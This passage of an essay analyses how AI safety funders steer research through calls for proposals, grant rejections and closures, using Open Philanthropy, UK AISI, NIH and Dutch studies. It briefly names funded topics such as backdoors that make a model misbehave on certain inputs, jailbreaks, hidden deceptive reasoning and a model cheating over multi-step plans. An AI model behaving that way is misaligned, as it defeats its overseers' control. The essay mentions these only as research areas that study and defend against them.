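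Donors on Manifund may, on a small scale, take their reasons from one another. Larsen gave Lightcone Infrastructure $10,000 in June 2025 and noted that it "can't get funded from many of the usual places". Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 that December, partly for the same reason. She may have taken the point from his comment, or both may already have known about Lightcone's finances. In either case, a third donor should count the two statements as one reason.

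The overall effect of publishing reasons would be hard to measure by comparing what happened after well-explained and poorly explained grants, because funders choose which grants to explain. Open Philanthropy said it would favour the most representative ones, which others might have been more likely to copy anyway. A funder could run a fairer test by choosing at random which rationales to publish at once and which to hold back for six months. During those months, it could ask researchers how promising they found each agenda, and why.

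## Calls for proposals and lists of favoured topics

A funder can also publish its preferences before it makes any grants, in a call for proposals, which is a public invitation to apply for money that usually lists the topics the funder favours. A grant database records only part of a call's effects.

A call steers research in four steps:

1. The funder publishes its topics.
2. Researchers decide whether to apply. Some already work on a listed topic, while others bend their plans to fit.
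3. Reviewers choose among the applications and may ask for changes before they approve one.
4. The winners do the work. Some rejected applicants also keep the new topic, because they have already read the literature, found collaborators and planned experiments.

Suppose 100 people apply to a call for proposals, 40 of whom changed topic to do so. The funder accepts ten, including four of those 40. If a quarter of the 36 who changed topic and were rejected keep their new topic, the call will have redirected nine rejected applicants and four funded ones. Someone who judged the call's influence from the list of grants would miss the nine and wrongly count six people who would have worked on the topic without the call.

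### What Open Philanthropy asked for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, interpretability, truthful and honest AI, and better ways of training models on human feedback. None of these was open to an agent foundations group that didn't use neural networks. But Open Philanthropy was still supporting MIRI through a two-year grant made in 2020, so the call did not list everything the funder would pay for.

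Open Philanthropy's call of November 2023 was much narrower. They wanted benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI agents built on language models could do consequential real-world tasks. A topic this specific makes it harder for applicants to present their existing work as a good fit.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was much broader. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, about 11% of what it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. It listed 21 research areas, starred its eight favourites, and marked three in which it would hold proposals to a high standard.

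| Group of areas | What the research involves | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Making models break their rules, and building defences | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Looking for deception and hidden reasoning | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Explaining or using a network's internal workings | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Predicting behaviour from theory or a network's structure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
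| Alternative approaches | Clarifying the risks, or inventing new agendas for superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone considering several research areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally choose one marked with a star. This advice was likely to have the most effect on people who had not yet chosen an area, since they had the least to give up.

The funder explained that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It did not intend the list as a ranking of the most important research, and it thought its priorities would probably change. A missing star was therefore much weaker evidence than a star. As an invented example, suppose the evaluators know half of all areas well. They star 70% of the good areas they know, 30% of the bad areas they know, and none of the areas they don't know. A reader who is 50% confident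 that an area is good should become 70% confident if it has a star, but should drop only to 43% if it doesn't. If the evaluators knew every area well, a missing star would lower the reader's confidence to 30%.

The daggers are harder to interpret. One of Open Philanthropy's two motivations for the call was to find safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems, and it was far from confident that any existing technique would. Yet it set a high bar for new agendas on this problem. It may have expected most such proposals to be weak, or doubted that it could identify the good ones. A theorist would have been wrong to read the dagger as a sign that the funder thought the problem unimportant.

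The stars were also a poor guide to future funding. The 2025 list included Timaeus's subject, how a network's structure develops during training, but without a star. Fifteen months after applications closed, Resolution, which Timaeus had helped to found, announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient, the funder's largest for AI safety. Coefficient made the grant outside the call, and it is only weak evidence that the funder prefers any one area.

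### How a call shapes a project

Open Philanthropy influenced more than the choice of topic. Its guide to the 21 areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), also set eligibility criteria for proposals and described roughly a hundred example projects.

One starred area was backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave on certain inputs. Researchers plant them to test whether safety methods can catch or remove them. The guide required applicants to assume an attacker with complete control over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Studies of weaker attackers, such as one who can only tamper with the human ratings used in training, were a lower priority and possibly ineligible. A security researcher already studying backdoors planted through tampered ratings could therefore have needed a different experiment to apply.

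Another starred area was jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. Open Philanthropy wanted only cases in which a model competently pursued a harmful goal. It excluded cases in which the model merely misunderstood or made something up, because it expected such failures to disappear as models improved. If that forecast is wrong, every project that met the criterion will have ignored the same failures.

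The initial application was only 300 words, and the funder aimed to invite the strongest applicants within two weeks to write a full proposal. The funder warned that it might ask applicants to connect their work to its own motivations. A researcher whose project had another purpose could do this by rewriting the introduction. The call would then change how the researcher described the work, but not the work itself.

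### Objections to the 2025 list

Alignment researchers commenting on the call disputed its priorities. One welcomed it but regretted how little of it concerned building AI systems that do what their developers intend. The commenter thought only one area, on alternatives to the usual way of training models to resist attacks, was mainly about this goal, and that most of the others involved evaluating models or doing basic science that might prove useful later.

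This commenter wanted more work on training systems with amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge answers they could not judge alone. The commenter also suggested rewarding an AI for each step an overseer approves of, instead of for the outcome, so that it has less to gain from a plan that cheats over several steps. The commenter conceded that such research needs a lot of computing and models close to the best available, so it suits AI companies better than universities and produces fewer papers per dollar. A topic could therefore be missing from the list because few likely applicants could do the work. The commenter still thought academics should try, since there are so many more of them.

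A second researcher doubted that philanthropic money would make much difference to these topics, because companies would develop the methods anyway if they made models more useful and would probably ignore them if they didn't. This researcher was more excited about new agendas for superintelligence, one of the daggered areas. After a long exchange, the second researcher conceded being at least somewhat wrong, and the two agreed that the call omitted some promising work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge spot errors.

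Neither objection proves that Open Philanthropy chose badly, but a newcomer who looked only at the stars on its list would not have known that specialists disagreed about them. Publishing a list in advance at least lets specialists object while the funder can still change where the money goes.

A funder can also lose interest in a topic before the research it encouraged is finished. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI. The topics included interpretability, oversight with AI assistance, and weak-to-strong generalisation (the study of whether a weaker model can successfully supervise a stronger one). Five months later OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list included several areas suited to interpretability researchers, but none specifically for weak-to-strong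 generalisation. Someone who had specialised in it for OpenAI's call would have had a harder time finding another grant.

### A list of underrated areas

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project said that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

Such a list can omit agendas that the institute considers more promising than the ones it includes, so readers should not treat it as a ranking. Suppose the community gives one agenda a 30% chance of being good and the institute gives it 50%, while both give a second agenda 60%. The institute would list the first agenda and omit the second. This makes sense if other funders already support the second agenda. But a researcher who followed the list without knowing how it was made would move towards the agenda that both the institute and the community consider less promising.

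The project launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. New partners brought the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

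The institute's staff also worked with shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would help, before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. The differences between a winner's final proposal and their earlier papers would therefore include changes the institute suggested after reading the first version.

Three of the awards show how much the two funders' preferences could differ. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. This resembles an area that Open Philanthropy had marked with a dagger, the design of new models that are easier to understand, where it was especially interested in reasoning in natural language. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann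 of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply theory about how rules and information affect behaviour to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict.

The economists are applying tools they already know to a new problem. Studies of other sciences suggest that persuading researchers to do this is much easier than persuading them to work outside their expertise.

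### How much money moves a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how scientists responded to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can propose almost anything in the NIH's open competitions, or they can answer a targeted call, for which the NIH sets money aside.

Myers needed to know how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call, so he used an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. For two documents *a* and *b*, it adds up a score over every topic:

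similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of topic in a × weight of topic in b)

weight = emphasis on the topic × √(1 / how common the topic is)

A document's emphasis on a topic depends on how often it uses the topic's terms. Sharing a rare topic counts for more because it is better evidence that two documents concern the same science. If the emphasis is equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score.

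Myers then estimated what made scientists apply, using about 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Only 0.055% of these pairs, or roughly 11,000, resulted in an application. Simply comparing large and small calls would understate the effect of money, because scientists expect a large call to draw more rivals. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the call and its similarity to their work, then added up everyone else's chances to estimate how many rivals that scientist should expect. He then estimated the effects of money and similarity again with expected competition held constant. In one version of the analysis, this made the estimated effect of money about 70% larger.

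Similarity still mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, while a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity for an NIH applicant. It would take the fourfold increase to make the scientist indifferent between these two projects, even though both are vaccine research on monkeys.

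The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $333,000. Myers's later lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), summarised the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's work by about 1%.

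The winners kept working in their new directions, and targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. In the 2018 abstract, Myers judged the costs and benefits of the two kinds of grant to be quite similar. By 2020 he thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset because the scientists who applied for it were more productive. If so, part of the benefit would come from the people a call attracts, and a funder could not expect the same results from whichever researchers were available.

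The fourfold figure may partly reflect scientists' doubts about the topics, as well as the difficulty of changing topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and a former director of its mental health institute cited neglected fields and high-risk science as reasons for issuing them. The Alignment Project chose its areas in much the same way. If scientists avoid a topic partly because they find it unpromising, attracting them to an equally distant topic that they liked would take less money.

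### What applying changes

In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, the economists Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) asked whether scientists gain anything from a failed grant application. They studied SINERGIA, a Swiss programme that funds joint projects by several research groups. SINERGIA is open to every discipline and has no list of wanted topics, so the study is evidence about applying for grants, not about targeted calls.

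Ayoubi and colleagues studied 775 scientists on 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, 45% of which succeeded. They matched each applicant with a similar scientist who had not applied, and compared how the two groups changed over the next five years. They estimated that applying increased a scientist's publications by 43%, whether or not the application succeeded. The gain is smaller in the plain averages, at about 16%. Applicants went from 32.5 papers in the five years before applying to 37.6 in the five years after, while the others stayed at about 30. The two figures probably differ because the main estimate uses logarithms, which give more weight to scientists who started with few papers.

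Applicants' papers received 33% fewer citations each. The study attributes this to the scientists having entered new fields, where it takes time to build a reputation. It measured learning by counting the journals that each scientist cited after the application but not before it. Applicants cited an average of 99 new journals, compared with 70 for the others. Much of this gap arose because applicants wrote more papers; per paper, they cited only about 14% more new journals. Rejected applicants cited slightly more new journals than winners (102 compared with 95), so the broadening did not depend on receiving the money.

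The grants helped people work together. Before applying, 42% of the rejected applicants had published with at least one of their proposed partners, and 61% did so afterwards. Among the winners, the share rose from 37% to 71%.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. Scientists may apply because they have just had a good idea or found a good partner, and they might have published more and explored new fields even without the competition. Ayoubi and colleagues ran a further test to allow for this and got similar results. A new journal in a reference list is also only a rough sign of a new topic.

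### What carries over to alignment

Changing topics is in some ways easier for alignment researchers than for NIH scientists. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Alignment researchers can use the same rented computing for different experiments. Knowledge is harder to transfer, because someone who has spent years on proofs about idealised agents would need a long time to become good at finding jailbreaks, although both count as alignment research.

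Alignment researchers may also have fewer alternatives. In Myers's model, a scientist answers a call only if it offers enough to cover the cost of changing topic plus the money they could expect elsewhere. Suppose a researcher would change topic for $60,000 but has a 10% chance of winning $200,000 in an open competition, worth $20,000 on average. The call must then offer an expected $80,000, compared with $60,000 if there were no open competition. Coefficient made roughly 70% of the field's grants by value in 2025, so its calls could probably get people already in the field to change topic for less money than the NIH results suggest. Its 2025 call also tried to attract machine learning researchers from outside the field, who have better alternatives, including jobs at AI companies, and may need larger offers.

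A short application form should weaken the effect that Ayoubi and colleagues found. SINERGIA applicants planned long projects with about three partners, while many people who answered Open Philanthropy's 2025 call may have written only 300 words. Applicants rejected at that stage have learned little from applying. The closest equivalents to the rejected SINERGIA applicants are the 41 shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project who did not win. They developed their proposals with the institute's help, and some may pursue the new topic with other funding.

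If researchers who change topic for a call stay with the new topic, as the winners of the NIH calls did, a list can go on influencing the field after the funder has replaced it. Truthful and honest AI was one of Open Philanthropy's four directions in 2021 but had no heading among its 21 areas in 2025. A researcher who moved into it for the first call had already done the work of changing topic, and would have to do it again to follow the funder to the next list.

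## Missing grants: budget cuts, rejections and closures

A funder can only turn down work it has examined, so the meaning of a missing grant depends on how much of the field the funder looked at. A researcher whose topic is on none of a funder's lists, and whose group has none of its grants, may conclude that the funder disliked the work even if the funder never looked at it.

### How far a missing grant should lower an estimate

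Take the funder from the earlier examples, which backs 70% of the good agendas it examines and 30% of the bad ones. Suppose it examines a share *s* of all agendas, chosen without regard to quality. Then:

P(no grant if the agenda is good) = 1 − 0.7*s*

P(no grant if the agenda is bad) = 1 − 0.3*s*

Suppose a funder rejects 30% of the good agendas it examines and 70% of the others. If it examines every agenda, someone who was 50% confident that an agenda is good should drop to 30% after seeing that it got no grant. If the funder examines only one in five, 86% of good agendas and 94% of the others get no grant, so the same person should drop only to 48%.

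| Share of agendas examined | Confidence after a grant | Confidence after no grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% |
| Half | 70% | 43% |
| One in five | 70% | 48% |
| One in twenty | 70% | 49% |

The middle column stays the same because a funder that examines fewer agendas makes proportionally fewer grants to both good and bad ones. An observer can therefore interpret a grant without knowing how many agendas the funder examined, but needs to know this to interpret the absence of a grant.

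The mistake grows with the number of funders. Suppose five independent funders each examine one agenda in five, and none of them backs a particular agenda. A reader who gave that agenda a 50% chance of being good should lower the estimate to 39%. A reader who assumes that all five examined it would lower the estimate to about 1%, and might abandon a reasonable line of research.

Funders don't choose what to examine at random, though. If trusted advisers steer a funder towards better work, so that it examines 40% of good agendas and 10% of bad ones, a missing grant should lower confidence in an agenda to 43%. That is a larger drop than the fall to 48% under a random search, even though the funder examines only a quarter of the field.

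### One grantmaker for technical safety

In 2023, Open Philanthropy was far from covering the whole AI safety field. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Ajeya Cotra wrote that until that October she had been the only person there who focused mainly on technical AI safety. She thought a good team should hear about most plausible new recipients and seriously consider a large share of them, but said hers had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage". She had not had time to invite open applications or build relationships with academics who might move into the field.

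The programme had also changed leadership and direction several times. Three of its staff left for other roles in 2021, and two colleagues divided the grantmaking until Cotra took over. By late 2023 she had closed most of the old programmes and was building new ones. A group funded under an earlier leader could lose its funding even if nobody thought its research had got worse.

### The apparent fall in technical grants

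A year later, an outsider tried to work out what Open Philanthropy was supporting. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, meaning tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. For everything else, it found a steep fall:

| Year | Technical grants excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
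| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024, projected | $10.8 million |

The projected fall from 2022 to 2024 was 82.6%. The analyst downloaded the public grant list, kept the grants labelled as AI risk, removed those that looked like policy work and sorted the rest by subject, mostly by title alone. A title such as "General Support" doesn't show how much of the money pays for interpretability and how much for evaluations. The work took a few hours, and the analyst admitted that there were definitely errors.

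The figures are also sensitive to a few large grants. The projection is consistent with scaling up about ten months of spending, so another $20 million grant before the end of the year would have reduced the fall to about 50%. Counting by award date puts all of Open Philanthropy's 18-month grant to Redwood Research in 2022, and that grant was almost as large as the projection for 2024.

Open Philanthropy's own figures suggest that its funding for technical research other than evaluations fell somewhat, but by much less than 82.6%. Cotra estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023. A 2025 hiring notice, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy*, gives $40 million for 2024. If roughly half of that was for evaluations, about $20 million was left for other technical work, a fifth less than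 in 2022. The outside count probably differs because it treated every grant that wasn't policy as technical, including money for training newcomers.

Observers thought the fall reflected the funder's priorities. The analyst concluded that very few grants went directly towards making AI systems aligned or controllable, and worried that people would learn from evaluations when dangerous systems had arrived, but that this wouldn't stop anyone from building them. In another forum thread, a user named Ozzie complained that the funder had sent "very mixed messages around AI safety" and given surprisingly little to technical work.

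Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's technical team, replied to Ozzie that the team had been short of people to assess grants for a year or two, partly because it had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. He was setting up a larger team and expected to publish an open call within months. This became the 2025 call, which covered 21 research areas.

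His two reasons mean different things for a researcher without a grant. If the team never looked at an agenda, the missing grant is almost no evidence against it. If the team looked and found nothing ready, the missing grant is some evidence against the projects it saw. But a good agenda can lack a ready project because nobody has had the money to plan one.

Evaluations also received a large share because people who built benchmarks had a way to apply. Most of the evaluation grants came from the 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents, while Cotra's team had no general application form for everyone else. This would have raised the share for evaluations even without a change of opinion about other agendas. In the terms of the example, the funder may have examined nearly all the benchmark projects that wanted money but only a small share of the interpretability projects. A missing grant would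 then have been much worse news for a benchmark researcher than for an interpretability researcher.

Technical grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS. The rise followed the new hires and the open call, which fits Favaloro's account. But staffing may not have been the only constraint, because over the same period the field grew and the funder became more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. A researcher who left interpretability in 2024 because the largest funder seemed to have lost interest would have left just before the money returned.

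More money has not brought full coverage either. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its work, though its AI staff has grown a good deal. Cotra's post implies that about 15 people worked on the three AI teams in October 2023, while an edition of Manifund's bulletin lists the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on AI safety.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. The grants included $5 million to Ought for an AI research assistant, $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory, and $250,000 for a survey of when experts expect AI to outperform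 humans.

The closure stopped all of these lines of funding at once, for reasons unrelated to any of them. Many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August. The fund never paid other grants it had promised. A commenter on Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) said that some organisations also avoided spending money they already had, in case the bankruptcy court demanded it back. An outsider who saw one of these groups shrink in 2023 could easily have thought that its research had failed.

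The loss of FTX funding also affected groups that had never applied to FTX. Cotra, Open Philanthropy's only full-time technical grantmaker, began making grants in late 2022. Open Philanthropy was helping to fund applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics, and they soon took up all her time. She had no time to look for new projects until around the end of January.

Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for funding in 2022. Suppose a funder that examines every agenda used to back 70% of good ones and 30% of bad ones, and now backs 50% and 15%. An onlooker who starts out 50% confident in an agenda should be 37% confident after learning that it has no grant, compared with 30% under the old standard. The missing grant is weaker evidence against the agenda because the funder now turns down some projects it would once have funded.

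### Were good projects going unfunded in 2023?

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote that grantmakers had long told him they had too few good projects, but within a month or two the main shortage had become money. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new fund backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had received far more promising applications than it could support, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money. He said that he was not a grantmaker and that this was mostly word of mouth.

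Some organisations confirmed parts of the claim. A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that it could use more money, and people from FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety said the same of their organisations. Each had an interest in attracting donors. Another commenter had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, who said their problem was a lack of qualified grantmakers.

Three months later, Skoglund and Jona (2023) looked at the evidence for a funding shortage in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Lightspeed had received about 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, which passes applications to many donors, had received about 500. The Long-Term Future Fund reported a gap of $450,000 a month. Skoglund and Jona thought a shortage was likely but said the number of applications couldn't prove it, because nobody outside the funds knew how many rejected projects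 were good enough to fund.

Even so, Lightspeed was bound to reject many applicants. It planned to distribute about $5 million, enough for about 130 grants of $38,000, the average size of a Long-Term Future Fund grant for AI safety in 2022. If 240 of the 600 applications deserved support, at least 110 of those would have received nothing, even without any mistakes by the evaluators.

Both accounts of the shortage can be correct because they describe different funders. A small fund can run out of money while the largest funder has money but no time to assess applications. In either case, good projects fail to get grants, and readers can't tell which cause was responsible from a public list of grants.

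One commenter thought FTX had made the squeeze worse by encouraging so many people to start projects. If so, the rejections of 2023 partly reflected optimism from the year before. The same commenter said FTX had set a low bar, although the *Overview* puts its acceptance rate at 4%, compared with 19% and 54% in two of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 rounds. Both could be true if FTX received enough weak applications.

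### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced in 2024 that it would leave a few causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Its leaders wanted to focus on fewer strategies, ones they found convincing and had time to engage with. Moskovitz said that each area also took energy and required him to defend it publicly.

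Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures, the donor they advised, chose not to fund it. The missing grants therefore reflected the donor's preferences rather than the staff's opinion of the research. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider the subject again.

Little evidence suggests that the withdrawal greatly reduced total funding for alignment research. The publicly identified exits were mostly in animal welfare and digital minds, and Open Philanthropy's technical grants grew the following year. Some groups did lose support, but Good Ventures' announcement didn't name them. A forum user started a thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, to collect examples, and one participant gave a language model the spreadsheet of 2024 grants to search for patterns.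 But that spreadsheet can't show whether the donors ruled out a missing project or the project never applied.

Some of the groups found other donors. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other funders toward work on catastrophic risks, including to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

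### What a rejection tells the applicant

Rejected applicants often don't know why they were turned down. Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote that the funder declines the vast majority of opportunities, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Often it thought the work was good but that it was not the right funder, or it had other priorities that quarter. He also wrote that applicants can't infer anything about the reason from the rejection itself. That is slightly overstated, since a funder with any judgement will reject bad proposals more often than good ones.

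He was more specific two years later, when the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser gave four reasons why groups that Coefficient considers successful can still be short of money:

- They want to depend less on Coefficient, and other donors' money is scarcer.
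- Their extra spending would do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options.
- They have only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't reassess every group every few months.
- They are waiting in Coefficient's queue.

Only the second reason involves judging the work, and only relative to other projects. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded nearly all of the five, most of them within the past year.

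A one-sentence explanation of a rejection can reverse what the applicant should conclude from it. Suppose a funder likes 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, but can afford only half of those it likes. An applicant who is 50% confident that their proposal is good should drop to 43% after a rejection without a reason. That confidence should instead rise to 70% if the funder says it liked the proposal but ran out of money, or fall to 30% if it says it was unconvinced.

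A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each group. This would help other funders choose whom to support, and Coefficient wouldn't have to publish its criticisms. It would still take staff time, which Coefficient is short of.

Researchers can also lose the chance to apply when a funder changes strategy. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting founders for new organisations. Muehlhauser said Coefficient would rather have had enough people to do both.

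### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

A rejection can also change what the applicant does next. The best evidence comes from American medical research. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 for its R01 grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. They compared applicants who scored just below the funding threshold with those just above it. The two groups had looked the same beforehand on every measure in the study, so luck largely decided who got the money.

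A year after the funding decision, the group of scientists who had narrowly missed an NIH grant had 11.2% fewer members still applying for or receiving NIH grants than the group who had narrowly won one. Wang and colleagues estimated that one near miss caused a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years.

The scientists who stayed did better than the winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They published about as many papers as the winners, although each received $270,000 less from the NIH over those years. Their advantage continued over the next five years, by which time the difference in funding had disappeared.

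A rough calculation suggests that selection does not fully explain the difference. If rejection mainly discourages weaker scientists, those who remain will have a better average even if the setback improved nobody's work. But if the extra 11.2% who left would have written as many papers as the others, with none in the top 5%, removing similar people from the winners would raise the winners' rate only from 13.3% to about 15%, still below the rejected scientists' 16.1%.

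Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This raised the remaining winners' average as much as possible, but the near-miss group still did better. The test assumes that anyone who stayed after a rejection would also have stayed after winning. This seems reasonable, but nobody can observe what the same scientist would have done with the opposite result.

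It is unclear why the survivors' work improved. New collaborators, new institutions and changes of research direction did not account for the gap, and Wang and colleagues suggest that greater effort may have contributed. They found tentative evidence that scientists who had narrowly missed a grant moved towards "hot" topics, but this didn't explain their success either. If alignment researchers react the same way, rejections could push them towards popular agendas even when the funder had no objection to the original one.

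Rejected alignment researchers can take only limited comfort from the study. It covers applicants who narrowly missed a grant, and Wang and colleagues could not say whether the benefit extends to those who fell well short. It measures success by citations, which can go to fashionable agendas as well as useful ones. The NIH runs regular competitions, so its rejected scientists could keep applying until they had caught up, whereas an alignment researcher may depend on a call that the funder has since closed. A well-paid job at an AI company may also make it easier to leave independent research than it was for a biologist.

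## Whether grants raise reputations and attract other money

Scientists who win one grant tend to win more, but this alone doesn't show that the first grant raised their reputations. The money may have improved their work, or they may have been better scientists all along. When a grant makes outsiders rate the recipient's quality higher, the effect is called certification. To measure it, researchers need a case where the grant could change people's opinion of some work without changing the work.

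### Papers written before an award

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, looked for a reputation effect in papers that scientists had published before winning an award. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American foundation, appoints leading biologists as investigators for five years at a time. An appointment brings prestige and a large research budget. The budget can improve an investigator's later papers but not those already in print, so if other scientists start to cite the earlier papers more often, better research can't be the reason.

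Azoulay and colleagues tried to match each of 7,469 papers that 424 scientists had published before becoming HHMI investigators between 1984 and 2003. Each match had to be by one of 2,375 scientists who had won a different prize early in their careers. It also had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and nearly the same citation record up to the appointment. The researchers found matches for 3,636 papers and excluded self-citations.

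Across all these papers, the appointment made little difference to citations, which rose slightly in the first year and then gradually fell back. The clear gain was for the 549 papers published in the year before the appointment. On average, they received about three more citations than their matched papers in the following year, and 24 more over ten years. The average comparison paper received 68 citations, so the gain would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

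The gain was larger where readers had less other evidence of a paper's quality. It was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on newer topics and papers that drew on distant fields. Younger and less cited scientists gained more than eminent ones. Azoulay told MIT News that the award adds little to a paper that has already appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*.

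Most of the gain in citations came from ordinary scientists, though HHMI's selectors might have contributed by reading the candidates' latest papers and then citing them. HHMI recruits these selectors from the National Academy of Sciences and its own established investigators, and papers without an author from either group supplied nearly nine tenths of the extra citations.

The money could still have helped indirectly, because an investigator's new research may lead readers to the older papers. This probably explains little of the gain in the first year, when few new projects would have been finished, but it may partly explain why the gain lasted.

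Papers that investigators wrote after their appointment received about ten more citations, or 12%, than papers by similar scientists. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when Azoulay and colleagues compared only papers from the same journal, so ignoring the journal would have made the award's effect look larger.

### The next grant

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, asked whether one grant leads to another. The Dutch research council gives recent PhDs a €250,000 grant called a Veni. Its committees rank the applicants, and everyone above a cutoff wins, so the study could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Wang and colleagues did for NIH grants.

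Not counting the Veni itself, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers after four years. After eight years the gap was €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much in total. The winners' later grants were no larger than the losers', but the winners got grants more often. The council's mid-career grant went to 26% of the narrow winners and 10% of the narrow losers. The winners were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% compared with 19%).

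Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Bol and colleagues call this a substantial part of the difference. They don't give an exact share, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. About 25% of the losers who applied were successful, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won rather than 10%, which closes 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, 18% of them would have won rather than 26%, which closes 52%. So roughly a third to a half of the gap probably had nothing to do with reviewers' opinion of the winners.

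Certification may explain some of the rest. The Veni didn't raise the winners' publications or citations above the losers', so reviewers were not just rewarding a better record. But the grant could also have given winners more time to write a good proposal.

The Dutch gap may be unusually large. In 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners later won another grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. As in the Dutch case, winners applied more often, but reviewers don't seem to have scored their later proposals any higher. The same data suggest that near-miss applicants who stayed in science had highly cited papers mainly because the most cited applicants were the most likely to reapply, not because the setback improved their work.

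As an easy remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to getting a grant. An applicant who missed the cutoff by one place but hears only "no" may take the rejection as a judgment of their ability.

### Certification or a prototype

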